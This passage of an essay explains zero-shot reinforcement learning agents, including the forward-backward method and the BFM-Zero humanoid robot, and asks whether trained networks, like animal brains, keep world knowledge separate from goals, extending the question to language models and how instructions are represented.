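Engineers have built agents that can switch to a new reward immediately. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by what they store. Some learn a single function that takes a description of the reward and returns the value of each action. Users can change the goal freely, but the network has no separate part for the map unless training happens to produce one. Others store expected future visits or features and combine them with the reward afterwards, as in Barreto and colleagues' library of policies.

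The *forward-backward* method belongs to the second group. It describes each task by a list of numbers, *z*, and approximates the expected visits under the policy for that task as:

*M*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s′*) × ρ(*s′*)

*F* and *B* are lists of numbers that the network learns, and ρ(*s′*) is how common state *s′* was in the training data. To set a new task, the user takes a sample of states, multiplies each *B*(*s*) by the reward in that state and averages the results to get *z*. The value of an action is then *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*. If the task is to reach one state, *z* is the *B* of that state.

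*B* is the same for every task, so it describes the world independently of the current goal. Like any SR, *F* depends on the policy, so it changes with *z*. The goal therefore enters twice, as it did in Carvalho and colleagues' policy networks. The designers built in this arrangement, including the division between *F* and *B*, and the agent learned the contents of both by training on many random values of *z*.

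Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, used the method to control a real humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained the network in simulation without specifying its later tasks, using 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long, as examples. The trained network showed behavioural separation, because it could follow a dance, take up a given pose or maximise a reward that a user had just written, such as one for walking at a certain speed or keeping the hands high. Adding two rewards together made the robot walk backwards with its arms raised.

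The separation between knowledge and goals is incomplete, because *z* doesn't contain all of the robot's goals. During training, Li and colleagues also rewarded movements that looked human and penalised ones that might damage the joints. These preferences became part of the policy, so the robot still tends to move in a human-like way when someone changes *z* to give it a new task. This is mostly welcome here, since the robot gets up naturally after someone pulls it over, but the same design could carry an unwanted preference from one task to the next.

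These agents also adapt more easily to a new reward than to a change in their environment. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines them as agents trained for a fixed environment in which only the reward changes. When Li and colleagues attached a 4 kg weight to the robot and asked it to stand on one leg, it lost its balance within five seconds. They then searched for a better *z* by trial and error, without changing the network, and the robot stood for more than 15 seconds. So they had to adjust the task description to compensate for a change in the body's dynamics, which belongs in the map.

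Such an agent also cannot optimize every possible reward exactly. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) shows that an exact version would need at least as many independent dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. A maze with 16 squares and 4 actions would need at least 64, which is feasible, but a humanoid robot has far too many possible states. In practice, these agents do well on rewards that resemble those their designers trained for or that their features can express, much like an animal with separate values only for food and water.

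### From animals to trained agents

The argument from brains to AI assumes that training puts networks under pressures like those that shaped animals. One such pressure comes from having several needs in surroundings that mostly stay the same. An animal gets hungry, thirsty and cold, and a single map that serves every need saves it from relearning the place for each one. The analogy is weak for an agent trained only to win one game. Its goal is the same in every episode, so training never favours keeping the goal separate, and stored values that combine map and goal may work just as well.

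The case for separating world knowledge from goals is stronger for agents trained on thousands of different tasks, whose goals are more varied than a rat's. Richens and colleagues' theorem supports the part of this case that concerns world knowledge. But variety may not be enough if an easier solution works, as the RNNs trained on simpler goals show.

Innate drives probably weaken the analogy between brains and trained networks most. The circuits for hunger and salt appetite exist before an animal has learned anything about its surroundings, so they can't contain a map of those surroundings. The map and the drives therefore start out separate and need a channel between them, as in Steven Byrnes's account. An ordinary artificial network has no built-in dr
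ive circuits. The reward belongs to the training program, outside the network, and training adjusts all the connections together, so knowledge of the world and preferences among outcomes can form in the same connections. Designers can restore the separation by adding a separate reward input, but then the brain is a model for their design, not evidence about what training does by itself.

The networks' lack of separate regions matters less, because brain regions don't divide neatly into map and goal either. The RNNs with 800 units also formed distinct codes for different future steps without any regions. But editing the goal by changing shared connections could also damage the map, so it would be safer to change the activity or the input.

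The need to save energy could make brains either more or less likely than large AI models to develop a general planner or map. Neurons use a lot of energy, and when Jensen and colleagues imitated this with a penalty, it favoured less demanding solutions on simple tasks. Large AI models have capacity to spare, so they could keep a general planner that they seldom need. They could also keep thousands of separate rules for particular tasks, which an animal with a small brain might have to replace with one map.

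What a network learns also depends on its training task. Current language models first learn to predict text, much of it about people pursuing different goals in the same world. To predict it well, a model may need to represent a person's goal separately from that person's surroundings. A separate code for goals is therefore more plausible in a language model than in an agent trained on one game. But a model that can represent a fictional character's goals need not use the same code for its own. Lawson and colleagues' results suggest that when developers then train the model on examples of successful work, it may learn the routes in those examples without learning to combine them.

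Users usually tell language models what to do in words, which makes the task easy to change and strengthens the behavioural analogy with brains. But facts about the world also arrive in words, whereas Jensen and colleagues' networks received rewards and walls through different inputs, and the brain has dedicated cells for thirst. A language model that reads "the pharmacy closes at six" has to work out from context whether this is information or a hint to hurry. It may store the two differently once it has understood the sentence, and researchers can look for that difference in its activity.

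Even if researchers find the instruction inside the model, it may play the same role as *z* in the humanoid robot, describing the current task while other preferences from training remain in the connections. Replacing the instruction could give the model a different task, but those preferences would still influence how it carried out the task.
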